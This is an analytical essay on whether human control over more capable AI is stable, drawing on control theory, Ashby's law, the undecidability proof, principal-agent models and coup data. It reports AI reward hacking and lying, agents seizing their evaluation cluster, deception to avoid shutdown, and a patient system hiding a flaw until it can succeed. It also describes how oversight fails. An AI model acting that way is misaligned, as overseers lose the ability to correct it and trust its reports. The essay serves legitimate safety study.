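# Is human control over a more capable AI system stable, and what would it cost to keep?

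## What does it mean to call control an unstable equilibrium?

The control problem is the question of how people can stay in charge of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is more capable than they are. Some writers call this control an unstable equilibrium. They mean that people could keep it only through constant and growing effort, much as a person keeps a broomstick upright on a palm, and that the effort would eventually fall short. Others reply that checking AI systems can take little effort, that AI systems can do much of the checking, or that people need control only for a limited time.

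### Control, alignment and oversight

Control is the ability of people to set, limit, correct and stop what an AI system does, whether or not the system wants the same things. Alignment is the degree to which the system's own aims match what the people responsible for it want. Either can exist without the other. Guards control a prisoner who would rather leave, while a good friend does what one hopes for without being guarded. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, treats control and alignment as separate families of risk, but *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes a wide sense of "control problem" that includes alignment. The distinction is useful here because people who were certain of a system's alignment would have much less need to control it.

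Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. The present question doesn't need a definition that broad, but they are right that control comes in degrees and that we have to ask who holds it and at what level.

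People can control an AI system without approving every action. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), they need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. Automated monitoring or limited permissions can help meet these needs. An organisation with the authority to shut a system down may still be unable to do so in practice if it has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards.

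Oversight is the monitoring, review, testing and intervention through which people exercise control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes the two more sharply, because laws and standards require "human oversight" without settling what it is. In its terms, control is operational and applies before or while a system runs, as with a hard limit on what the system can do or a person who must approve a step. Oversight comes afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and includes audits of logs, accident reports and liability for harm. Oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering a control, so an alarm that flags odd behaviour is useless unless somebody can then step in. The distinction matters because nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control after discovering it, whereas a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment that it discovers a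 day late.

### Two senses of equilibrium

In dynamics, the study of how things change over time, an equilibrium is a state that stays the same if nothing disturbs it. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses a stick to illustrate stable and unstable equilibria. A stick hanging straight down is in a stable equilibrium because, after a push, it swings and, with a little friction, settles back where it was. A stick balanced upright on the palm is in an unstable equilibrium. It could in principle stand forever, but the slightest tilt grows, and the stick falls faster the further it tilts.

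Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, uses the word "equilibrium" differently. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no party gains by departing alone. For example, where everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by moving to the left. The definition doesn't require that the parties return to those choices after a disturbance. Suppose every driver tossed a coin before each trip to choose a side of the road. Neither side would be safer, so no driver would gain by departing alone, and this too is a Nash equilibrium. But if a few drivers began to favour the right, it would become the safer side and everyone else would gradually switch to it, so this equilibrium is unstable in the dynamic sense.

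Arguments about AI need to address two questions. The first, from game theory, is whether each party would keep doing its part, and inspections pose an old problem here. If a system with its own aims complies because it is checked, the overseers find no violations, and if they judge by results, they gain by cutting the checks. Once they do, the system gains by violating. So "always check, always comply" is not an equilibrium when checks cost money, unless something else, such as a law, requires the overseers to keep checking. The second question, about dynamics, is whether a small lapse leads to larger ones, as it would if a system could use one permission it should not have to get the next. "Unstable equilibrium" properly refers to this second question.

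### Three claims that travel together

A person who calls control unstable may be asserting any of these:

1. Upkeep: control lasts only while people keep working at it.
2. Instability: without correction, small losses of control grow.
3. Exhaustion: the correction will in time become unaffordable or impossible.

Only exhaustion implies that people are going to lose control, and neither of the others entails it.

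Upkeep does not even entail instability. A heated house needs fuel all winter, but if somebody leaves a window open for ten minutes the temperature dips and then recovers. Something similar holds in a model by three economists. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write that the present arrangement, with humans checking the work of machines, is "dynamically unstable". But one of their own propositions describes a stable state. They treat alignment as a quantity between 0 and 1. It drifts down because of the gap G between what AI agents can do and what people can verify, and human effort T pushes it back up. If effort and gap both stay fixed, alignment settles at

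T / (T + ηG),

where η sets the strength of the drift. Take η as 1 for illustration. With an effort of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at about 0.56, and after a disturbance it returns there. With an effort of 0.1 it settles at 0.2. Less work buys a worse result, with no runaway, and only if people stop altogether does alignment decay towards zero.

Catalini and colleagues worry that the gap will grow. If it doubles, people have to double their effort to hold alignment at 0.56. Meanwhile, automation reduces the human expertise that checking requires. They may well be right, but this is a forecast about how much effort correction will take, so it belongs to the exhaustion claim. They also describe a loop that would be instability in the strict sense, in which the experts' corrections become training data that widens the gap further, but they leave it out of their core model.

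The exhaustion claim can also stand without the other two. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes over AI risk, reconstructs an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Even if he is right, this shows only that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, not that control will fail within any period people care about. Whether it does depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that people lose control for good, given that they have kept it so far. At a steady rate of one in a thousand, control has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, compared with about 37% at one in a hundred.

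### What feedback can do

An unstable system can also be controlled without exhausting the controller. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) describes the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some conditions, any upward or downward pitch of its nose grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every eighth of a second. Flying it by hand would be like balancing a one-foot stick, which no pilot could do for more than a short while. Computers that read the sensors 80 times a second kept the aircraft stable through several years of test flights.

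The arithmetic behind this fits on one line. Let x be the size of a deviation from where people want a system to be, a the rate at which it grows by itself, and k the rate at which correction shrinks it. Then

x′ = (a − k)x,

where x′ is the change in x per unit of time. Suppose a is 10% a month. If k is 15%, the deviation halves in about 14 months. If k is 5%, it doubles in about 14 months. The underlying situation is equally unstable in both cases, and the whole difference lies in whether correction outpaces growth. As applied to AI this is an illustration and no more: the figures are invented, and a real loss of control would hardly fit into one number.

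Even so, the model helps explain how much work it takes to keep control. Suppose one unit of new deviation arrives each month. With k at 15%, the total settles at 20 units, and the overseers undo 3 units a month. With k at 11%, only just above a, the total settles at 100 units, and they undo 11 a month. Overseers with more capacity end up with less to correct because they catch deviations before these have had time to grow, though the capacity itself costs money. Small corrections can maintain an unstable equilibrium, just as small movements keep the stick balanced when it is near upright, provided that somebody is always watching.

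### Delay, and corrections that are too small

So far the overseers have reacted at once. Real ones act on last month's audit or last week's logs. If their information is τ old, the equation becomes

x′ = ax(t) − kx(t − τ).

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) show in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that no choice of k can stabilise this case once the lag reaches 1/a. If a is 10% a month, the lag must be under 10 months, and even that limit applies only when k is barely larger than a. By their formula, the lag has to stay below about 7.5 months with k at 15%, and below about 4.4 with k at 30%. When the information is stale, correcting harder makes things worse, because the overseers are responding to a deviation that has since changed, and they overshoot.

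Kunisch and Rodrigues get around this limit by basing the correction on a forecast of where the system will be when the correction takes effect. That requires a good model of the system, which overseers of a more capable AI might lack. Delay also still causes problems with forecasting. Leong and Doyle prove that for an unstable system with a lag, measurement errors grow in the worst case by a factor of at least e^(aτ), however the controller is designed. In the example, that factor is about 2.7 for a lag of 10 months and about 20 for a lag of 30.

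Corrections also have a maximum size. Stein stresses that with bounded correction an unstable system is only "locally stable", meaning that feedback can correct small disturbances but not large ones. If deviations grow at a rate a and overseers can undo at most U units a month, any deviation above U/a will grow faster than they can correct it. At 10% growth a month, that threshold is ten months' worth of correction. The Swedish Gripen fighter, also an unstable design, crashed on landing in 1989, and press reports that Stein cites attributed the crash to limits on how fast its control surfaces could move. For AI, limited correction is arguably a more serious worry than slow drift, because a record of successful small corrections is little evidence of what would happen after a large shock.

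As a rule of thumb, Stein wants the range of frequencies over which a control system responds faithfully to be ten times the growth rate. The X-29's ratio was less than seven, and it flew only because it was exempted from the usual safety margins. It also carried three digital control channels and three analogue ones as backup, because losing control would have meant losing the aircraft. Keeping control takes effort and sacrifice of this kind in every period. For an AI system, these include computing power, staff time, delay and the uses of the system that people forgo.

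### More capable than whom?

"More capable" can mean several things, which make control harder in different ways. Greater speed raises a and makes any given lag more harmful. Manheim and Homewood call it a speed mismatch when harm arrives before anyone can understand what is happening and react. Speed alone does not make control impossible, however. A car's fuel injector works far too fast for a person to supervise, but engineers can control it with limits set in advance because they know every situation that matters. They lose that advantage with a system that can work in many fields, and no single overseer would have the expertise to judge all of its work.

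The stick is a poor guide to a system that plans, because a stick cannot choose when to fall. A system that planned against its overseers could deviate when they were not watching and keep its deviations out of whatever they measure, so their measurements would no longer show the true x. The number of copies also matters. A thousand copies produce a thousand times as much work to check, and if they share a flaw, they may all go wrong together, causing the kind of large shock that bounded correction handles worst.

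But overseers have tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that human operators' thinking speed, expertise and attention limit which systems they could control. It also suggests that AI systems that do not pursue goals of their own could check another system's proposed actions and block the unsafe ones. The capability gap that matters is therefore between the overseen system and its overseers with their tools. Computers let pilots keep the X-29 in the air, which they could not have done for long alone. How well this comparison applies to AI depends on whether the tools are trustworthy, and Catalini and colleagues expect an AI checker to share many of the blind spots of the system it checks.

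Whether the exhaustion claim is true depends on questions of fact that we can't answer just by calling control "unstable". It depends on whether lapses grow faster as systems improve, and whether the overseers' tools improve quickly enough to correct more and to shorten the lag. It also depends on how much oversight costs in each period, whether that cost is rising relative to what the systems earn, and whether competing developers and states would keep paying it. A third question is whether a more capable system could do part of the work of keeping itself under control, and whether people could tell if it stopped. Finally, it matters whether control has to last forever or only until people have good grounds to hand over some decisions.

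## Why might controlling a more capable system take effort without end?

Several writers have tried to show from general principles that people would have to work ever harder to keep control, or would lose it whatever they did. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) responded to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's planning would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He did not expect built-in rules to help either, since rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted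 rival.

The prisoner in the analogy has plenty of time to think but gets little new information, because each year of the prisoner's time brings only half a minute's worth of news from outside. Thinking fast helps the prisoner find a way out if there is one, but whether one exists depends on how the masters built the house.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its usual form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another whose interests may differ. He divided the remedies into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals, and he regarded capability control as a temporary measure at best. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws on several fields to argue that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled". The word "fully" makes the claim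 easier to defend but less alarming, because people don't fully control banks or power stations either.

### A system that wants what its overseers forbid

Suppose a system wants something that its overseers forbid. It then has a reason to look for ways around their safeguards for as long as it goes on wanting that thing, and while the overseers have to close every route, the system needs only one. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, calls the result a "perpetual arms race of mistrust". People would constantly have to monitor and outwit increasingly capable AIs, and the AIs would have an incentive to get better at deception so that nobody shut them down or modified them. (Barnett's remedy is to give AI systems some legal rights, to which Steven Byrnes replies that the same race would arise wherever people drew the line.)

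The argument depends on Barnett's explicit premise that at least some AI agents will have goals that people don't share. If that premise were false, people would still have to check the system's work for mistakes, but they wouldn't face an opponent looking for gaps in the checks.

A difference in aims does not always create a control problem. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans sets out conditions for one in a model where the strong can take resources from the weak. The AI has to be stronger than the person who switches it on, and it has to want more resources than that person and everyone no stronger than them hold together. If it wants less than that, the conditions for the person to lose everything are not met, however strong the AI is.

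Some evidence suggests that current systems have aims opposed to their developers'. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that today's training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their own evaluation. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks this unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. So a system can threaten safeguards without having grand ambitions. But the effort to control such systems will be endless only if later training methods have the same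 defect, and the evidence for that is thinner. Christiano claims that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes, which leaves open the possibility that one of them will work.

Opposed aims make the effort endless only if new flaws keep appearing in the safeguards. If the safeguards start with 100 flaws, no new ones appear, and the overseers fix a tenth of the remainder each month, about eight are left after two years, and the work gets lighter throughout. New flaws will keep appearing if the system keeps getting more capable, because it can then exploit gaps it couldn't a year earlier, or if people keep giving it new kinds of work. At a fixed level of capability, the overseers could have less to do each year even if the system's aims still oppose theirs.

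According to *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that people can stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, provided that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. He accepts that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, but doesn't know a good way to set one.

However, overseers often learn which flaws to patch because somebody has tried to use them. A patient system that had found one decisive flaw would have good reason to wait to use it until it could succeed, and the overseers would then take false reassurance from their falling count of flaws.

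### The slow chief executive

A second argument would apply even if the system's goals matched people's exactly. In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets five conditions for meaningful human control. People must be able to understand what the system is doing, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that such control over superintelligence is essentially unattainable, and illustrates the difficulty with a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50 the rate of their fast-growing company.

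One week for the executive is 50 weeks for the company, or about a year. While he sleeps for eight hours, 400 company hours pass, equal to ten 40-hour working weeks. If he works 50 hours a week, he has one hour for each company week. At ten minutes a decision, he can make six decisions per company week, and somebody else has to make the rest.

His information also becomes outdated quickly. If deviations grow at 10% a month, Kunisch and Rodrigues's result implies a ten-month limit on delay, which is only six days for him. He therefore can't go a week without new information unless he can forecast what the company will do.

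In Clark's (2025) retelling of the story in *Import AI 435*, the staff develop well-meaning ways to work around the executive, because he is too slow and too often absent for the company to wait for him. This arrangement could well be unstable in the strict sense. Each decision made without him leaves him knowing less about the business, which makes him a worse judge of the next one and gives the staff a better reason to make that one without him too.

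But the slow executive spends about as much time on his company as a board of directors that meets for one day six times a year, and boards do sometimes dismiss chief executives. They can do this because they have auditors, lawyers and courts that work at the company's speed. The executive needs deputies who work that fast too. Most of the deputies overseeing a fast AI system would have to be AI systems themselves, so this argument depends on whether people could trust them.

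People can also make the company wait. Suppose that a fraction f of the work has to go at human speed and the rest runs 50 times faster. The company as a whole then runs

1 / (f + (1 − f)/50)

times as fast as people would alone. If everything needs human approval, f is 1 and the advantage disappears. With f at 10% the company is still about 8.5 times as fast, and with f at 1% about 34 times. Control therefore costs a good deal of speed, but people can choose how much of it to buy, and they might get most of what matters from a small fraction of the decisions if they knew which ones to pick. Aguirre himself favours slowing things down. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on computation, partly so that AI systems can't operate too quickly. Whether rival developers would accept the delay is a separate matter.

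His five conditions are also strict when taken together. If people couldn't follow a system's reasoning but could still limit it, overrule it and switch it off, they would have a fair amount of control in the ordinary sense, but not meaningful control by his definition. Understanding still matters, because people who don't know what a system is doing may not know when to switch it off.

*Control Inversion* describes fundamental obstacles to control, but Aguirre allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers used formally verified systems (ones with mathematical proofs about their behaviour) and expanded their capability gradually. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His argument is therefore a forecast about the path developers are on, and it depends on how fast the gap between AI and human capability opens. In an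 interview summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees "a reasonable chance" that within a year developers will produce systems that people would have very little chance of controlling. If he is right, there is little time to find trustworthy AI systems to which people could delegate oversight.

### Does a controller need as many moves as the system?

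The third argument comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines, animals and organisations. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Let V(D) be the number of different disturbances that can occur, V(R) the number of responses open to the regulator, and V(O) the number of different outcomes that remain when the regulator plays as well as it can. Assume that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then

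V(O) ≥ V(D) / V(R).

The proof is by counting. Each response can turn at most one disturbance into a given outcome, so V(R) responses can turn at most V(R) disturbances into it. The V(D) disturbances must therefore lead to at least V(D)/V(R) different outcomes.

A random disturbance sets a dial to one of six positions, numbered 0 to 5. An overseer can then leave the dial alone or turn it three places. If the overseer turns it only when it lands on 3, 4 or 5, it always ends at 0, 1 or 2. With two responses to six disturbances, no overseer can narrow the outcomes to fewer than three, since 6/2 = 3. An overseer who wants the dial always to end at 0 needs six responses.

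The worry for AI is that a more capable system can do more kinds of things, including some that nobody has anticipated, so its overseers must keep adding responses just to maintain the control they have. Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four requirements for being in control. In their account, it includes more than brute force, such as how often a controller can intervene and whether it will actually decide to use the powers it has.

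The law is correct, but its bound depends heavily on the assumption that every difference between outcomes matters, and an overseer rarely cares about every difference. Suppose positions 0, 1 and 2 on the dial are all safe and 3, 4 and 5 are all dangerous. The overseer with two responses can now keep the dial safe every time. In general, if up to m disturbances can lead to equally good outcomes under the same response, the bound falls to V(D)/(m × V(R)), which here is 6/(3 × 2) = 1. A controller therefore has to match only the variety that matters, which may be a small part of the total.

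Overseers can also reduce V(D) in advance. If they fix the dial so that it can land only on 0 or 3, two responses are enough to bring it to 0 every time. Limiting an AI system's permissions reduces V(D) in the same way. An emergency stop has the same outcome whatever the disturbance was, so Ashby's assumption doesn't apply to it. It requires only that the stop works and that somebody uses it in time.

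Even where overseers need more responses, the effort need not grow in proportion. Ten independent yes-or-no controls give 1,024 combinations, and adding an eleventh doubles that to 2,048. But choosing the right combination also takes more information about what the system is doing, and this may well be the harder part.

All these replies have drawbacks. Restricting a system in advance also removes some of the uses people wanted it for. Sorting outcomes into safe and dangerous requires someone to know which are which, and a system that works in many fields could produce outcomes nobody has sorted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says the value of limited permissions and automated monitoring depends on whether they still constrain the behaviour that matters when conditions change. So an overseer would have to revise the list of dangers from time to time, though this would be much less work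 than matching a system move for move.

### What the undecidability proof covers

The most formal of the arguments is a theorem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, build on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program would eventually stop or run for ever. Problems that no program can solve in every case are called undecidable. Their proof runs as follows:

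1. Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, which took any program and any input and always reported correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and only then. By applying the harm checker to it, one could find out whether T stops.
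4. Since T and I could be anything, this would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program on any input and that its programming language contains at least one harmful operation. The paper concludes that nobody can compute how to contain such a system.

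The proof doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies equally to any device that can run arbitrary programs, such as a phone, so if the theorem showed that people can't control a superintelligence, it would also show that they can't control their phones. According to the same paper, people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee that these are safe.

Undecidability rules out a single method that gives the right answer about every program, but some programs can still be checked. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints one word and stops is harmless. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2014 paper, notes that Turing's result allows an algorithm to answer the halting question for some inputs, although every algorithm that attempts all inputs will err on infinitely many.

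Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The strategy must therefore never stop a harmless program, and the theorem doesn't apply without this requirement. A cautious checker could run only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would reject many harmless programs, which would make it less useful, but no harmful program could run as long as the proofs were sound and harm was correctly defined. Developers could then design systems to be easy to check, as engineers already do for some safety-critical software.

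Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think it can't help with superintelligence. They say a machine meant to deal with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need to take in the state of the whole world, and no available technique could verify it. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which restrictions would leave a system worth having, and their theorem doesn't support it.

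One of the paper's examples is the busy beaver, the program that writes the most symbols before stopping among all very simple programs of a given size. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, nobody knew the answer even for programs with five internal states, because about 40 candidates had resisted analysis. The best program known, which two researchers had found in 1989, stopped after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state program that stops runs for longer. People can therefore settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, but this one took decades, and the six-state case is vastly harder. A developer who hopes to prove things about a large system should design it for that purpose from the start.

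### Control that has to last for ever

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that control would be difficult because of how long it would have to last. They consider a population of machines that can maintain and reproduce itself. Some machine parts and pieces of code will happen to have effects that help them persist and spread, and these will become more common, as in natural selection. Machines don't need breathable air or food, so the conditions that suit them differ from those that suit people. Landry and Ellen argue that selection would, over time, push the environment towards what machines need. People would have to keep correcting for this indefinitely, while the machines kept learning and changing.

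This argument applies even if no single system has a forbidden goal or plans anything. Control would be unstable in the proper sense, because parts that spread produce more parts that spread. Getting alignment right once might also not be enough, since selection could change the aims of later machines even if the first ones were perfectly aligned.

But *Limits to Control*, a collection of posts on the argument, defines a fully autonomous AI as an assembly of artificial components that goes on learning and maintaining itself without needing people or other living things. So the argument applies only after people have let machines run their own mines, factories and power stations. Until then, people decide which machines get built and which code gets copied, much as breeders decide which animals have young. They may choose badly, for example by favouring systems that merely appear helpful,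 but they can still correct their mistakes. Exact copying and limits on learning would also leave selection with less variation to act on. Landry and Ellen could fairly answer that a system held within such limits is not the autonomous system they are writing about. Their argument is then a reason not to build a self-sufficient machine economy, and it applies much less to control over machines that depend on people.

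The claim that control must fail needs further argument. The same collection defines an AI dynamic "that cannot be sufficiently controlled" as one that reaches some conditions that are both unsafe and beyond a fundamental limit to control. By definition, people couldn't control such a dynamic if it existed. It is harder to show that real machine populations would have one, and that people couldn't keep them away from those conditions.

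The length of time doesn't settle the matter either. "Long term" in these definitions means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. If the risk of losing control is a steady 0.1% a year, people have about a 74% chance of keeping control for 300 years and almost none of keeping it for 10,000. Any constant risk, however small, makes loss certain eventually. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and each year is 1% lower than the year before, the yearly risks add up to only 0.1 over all future years, and the chance that people never lose control is about 90%. Loss is also certain if the risk rises, or if it falls too slowly. Landry and Ellen argue that selection would keep the risk up. Better tools and accumulated experience would push it down, and no general principle determines which effect is larger.

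### Upkeep, instability or impossibility

If AI systems pursue things people have forbidden and keep getting more capable, people can't build safeguards once and then leave them. This doesn't by itself show that control is unstable, which would require that one successful evasion made the next one easier. Ashby's law also supports the view that control needs continuing effort, because the minimum number of different responses a controller needs grows with the number of differences that matter.

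The strongest arguments that control is unstable are those from the slow executive and from selection among machines. In both cases, one loss of control can help cause the next, even if nobody planned it. That makes these arguments more troubling than the arms race for someone who expects alignment to go well. But neither establishes how fast the losses would grow, which determines whether ordinary correction would be enough.

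Only the undecidability theorem proves that something is impossible, namely a checker that is right about every program. Yampolskiy may well be right that perfect, guaranteed control over an unrestricted system for all time is impossible. But none of the five arguments shows that people could not control a system they had designed to be checkable, slowed down where it mattered and kept dependent on them, for as long as they had reason to. Each of those measures requires sacrifices, and these arguments can't settle whether people could make them and would keep making them.

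## Do weaker or less expert parties keep control of stronger ones elsewhere?

People often depend on others who know more than they do or could overpower them, as shareholders depend on managers and elected governments on armies. Those who think AI is controllable point out that such arrangements usually hold. Those who doubt it point to what it takes to maintain them and how badly they sometimes fail. Both sides need to explain why human cases are evidence about AI.

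### What a better-informed agent can gain

Bostrom applied the principal-agent problem to AI. In this problem, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows things the principal doesn't, such as how hard the agent has worked. An agency rent is what the agent gains from this knowledge, beyond the pay that would otherwise be enough to get the job done.

Suppose a job costs the agent 10 in effort. It succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works hard and 40% of the time if not. A principal who could see the effort would pay 10 for it. A principal who sees only the result, and can't fine the agent for failure, has to offer a bonus for success. Hard work raises the chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 25 to make the work worthwhile. The agent then earns 20 on average, and 10 of that is rent. In general, if effort costs c and the chance of success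 is p with effort and q without it, the rent is

cq / (p − q).

Intelligence doesn't appear in this formula, but it could affect q. If a more intelligent agent could make careless work pass for success 70% of the time, the rent would rise from 10 to 70. A more capable agent therefore costs the principal more if it can fake results, but doesn't necessarily cost more otherwise.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies this theory and the law of agency to AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the theory fits AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, because their aims differ from their principals' and they have information their principals lack. But economists developed the theory for people and firms, and there is a long-running dispute about how much we can learn from it about agents smarter than their principals.

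### Hanson, Christiano and the child monarch

In 2019 Christiano described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints, while people gradually lose influence over where society is going. Some systems would seek influence for its own sake and might eventually seize resources. The economist Robin Hanson replied, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), that this didn't fit what economists know about agents. Economists have found that delegation is harder when agents can hide more of what they do, results are noisier or agents can coordinate more easily. Hanson knew of no finding that smarter agents are worse, all else equal. Most models already assume that the agent reasons perfectly, yet it earns only modest rents (pay beyond what it would take to hire it). He expected people's losses to their agents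 to grow roughly in proportion to the work they delegated.

Hanson illustrated this with a twelve-year-old monarch who needs agents to manage the kingdom, and doubted that smarter agents would leave the child worse off. Christiano answered that the child is worse off when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer more and more to advisers whose work is too complex for a child to follow. Christiano also objected that in the standard models the principal is as clever as the agent. Hanson said that some models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these don't produce huge rents either.

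For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson searched widely and consulted specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers that modelled a principal more limited than the agent. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't require enormous rents. Ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively rich, much as China's growth has created a powerful rival to the United States while also making Americans better off. The danger would come later, if there were a conflict. Carlier and Davidson point out that if an agent spent her wages on a gun and shot her principal, economists wouldn't count the harm as an agency rent.

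Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that one could easily write a model without this assumption. In such a model, a principal might reward an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, unaware that one way to do it would kill everyone. Economists seldom write these models because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions, and Garrett warned against taking their absence as evidence that such outcomes can't happen. The models also usually assume that contracts can be enforced. Carlier and Davidson expect that people would soon notice if they couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems, and would stop using them. That seems too hopeful if a system keeps its agreements until it is strong enough to break them.

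Hanson complained that they had overstated his position. He had claimed only that those who think AI is radically different from other agents need to argue for that view, and he noted that critics can say of any theory that its assumptions may be false. His narrow claim still holds, since nobody produced a model in which intelligence alone makes rents grow enormously. But this is weak evidence that people would keep control, because the models' assumptions mostly rule out the ways people might lose it.

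A reader's comment on *And the AI would have got away with it too* adds that Hanson writes about the average agent, while Christiano's concern applies if even one agent turns dangerous. If each of 1,000 independent agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning dangerous, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. Human principals can usually survive one disloyal employee because the others are about as able and don't share the disloyalty. They can also keep rents down by making agents compete. Carlier and Davidson suggest that AI systems might compete more because they are easy to copy. However, copies with the same aims might act more like a single agent than like competitors.

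### Armies that could take over

Carlier and Davidson think that military security may offer a closer parallel than ordinary employment, because guards have sometimes killed the rulers they were protecting. Armed forces also plainly have more force than the civilian rulers who control them. Besley and Robinson (2010) write in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* that these rulers must both build an effective military and control it. These aims conflict. In the model in *Soldiers or Bureaucrats?* (Leon 2009), a general's chance of a successful coup rises in proportion to the army's capability, so an army better able to win wars is also better able to overthrow the government.

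Shared interests help explain why generals so often obey. In Leon's model, both the general and the politician gain from winning a war. If war is very likely, the general would rather prepare for it than govern. If war is unlikely, the politician can keep the general content with a role in civilian policy. Coups are most likely when the chance of war is moderate, because generals may then want power while politicians still need them to concentrate on defence. Leon found this pattern in data on wars and coups between 1965 and 1999.

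Pay and budgets also affect control of an army. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, study ruling elites that use an army to hold down the population. An elite that wants a strong army has to pay soldiers high wages and make policy concessions to them, or risk a coup. Budgets are a means of oversight too. Levy, in *From Republican to Market Control*, describes a shift from supervising the military through the social groups that soldiers come from to monitoring focused on its resources.

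Governments commonly divide their forces into separate services, which makes it harder for any one commander to bring all of them into a plot. But Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, argues that self-interested service chiefs would compete for budgets, so the army might recommend artillery and infantry even where a missile would do the job more cheaply. Professional norms can reduce officers' temptation to meddle in politics, but they don't give ministers the officers' knowledge. Bland (1999), in *Managing the 'Expert Problem' in Civil-Military Relations*, notes that senior officers and defence officials monopolise technical expertise and interpret the policies they carry out. A minister who is in no danger of a coup can therefore still have limited control over what the army does.

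Keeping control can require deliberately accepting some weakness. In Leon's model, when a politician keeps the general busy with civilian policy, coups can't succeed, but the country loses any war it has to fight. Acemoglu and colleagues identify another problem. A new democracy that inherits a powerful army will want to reform it, and soldiers who expect this have a reason to stage a coup first. The government can't reassure them by promising to leave them alone, because it can't bind itself to keep the promise. They find that a foreign threat can make democracy safer, because soldiers can see that the government will go on needing them. Overseers might face a similar problem with an AI system that had aims of its own and expected them to retrain or replace it.

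Coups are one measure of how often control fails. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a widely used dataset that Powell and Thyne still update. *Coups and Regimes*, a self-published analysis, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded, in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). That is about one attempt for every 25 country-years and one success for every 50. The risk is very uneven. Eleven countries account for 154 of the attempts, and Bolivia alone for 23. If every country instead faced a steady 2% risk of a successful coup each year, only about 13% would get through a century without one.

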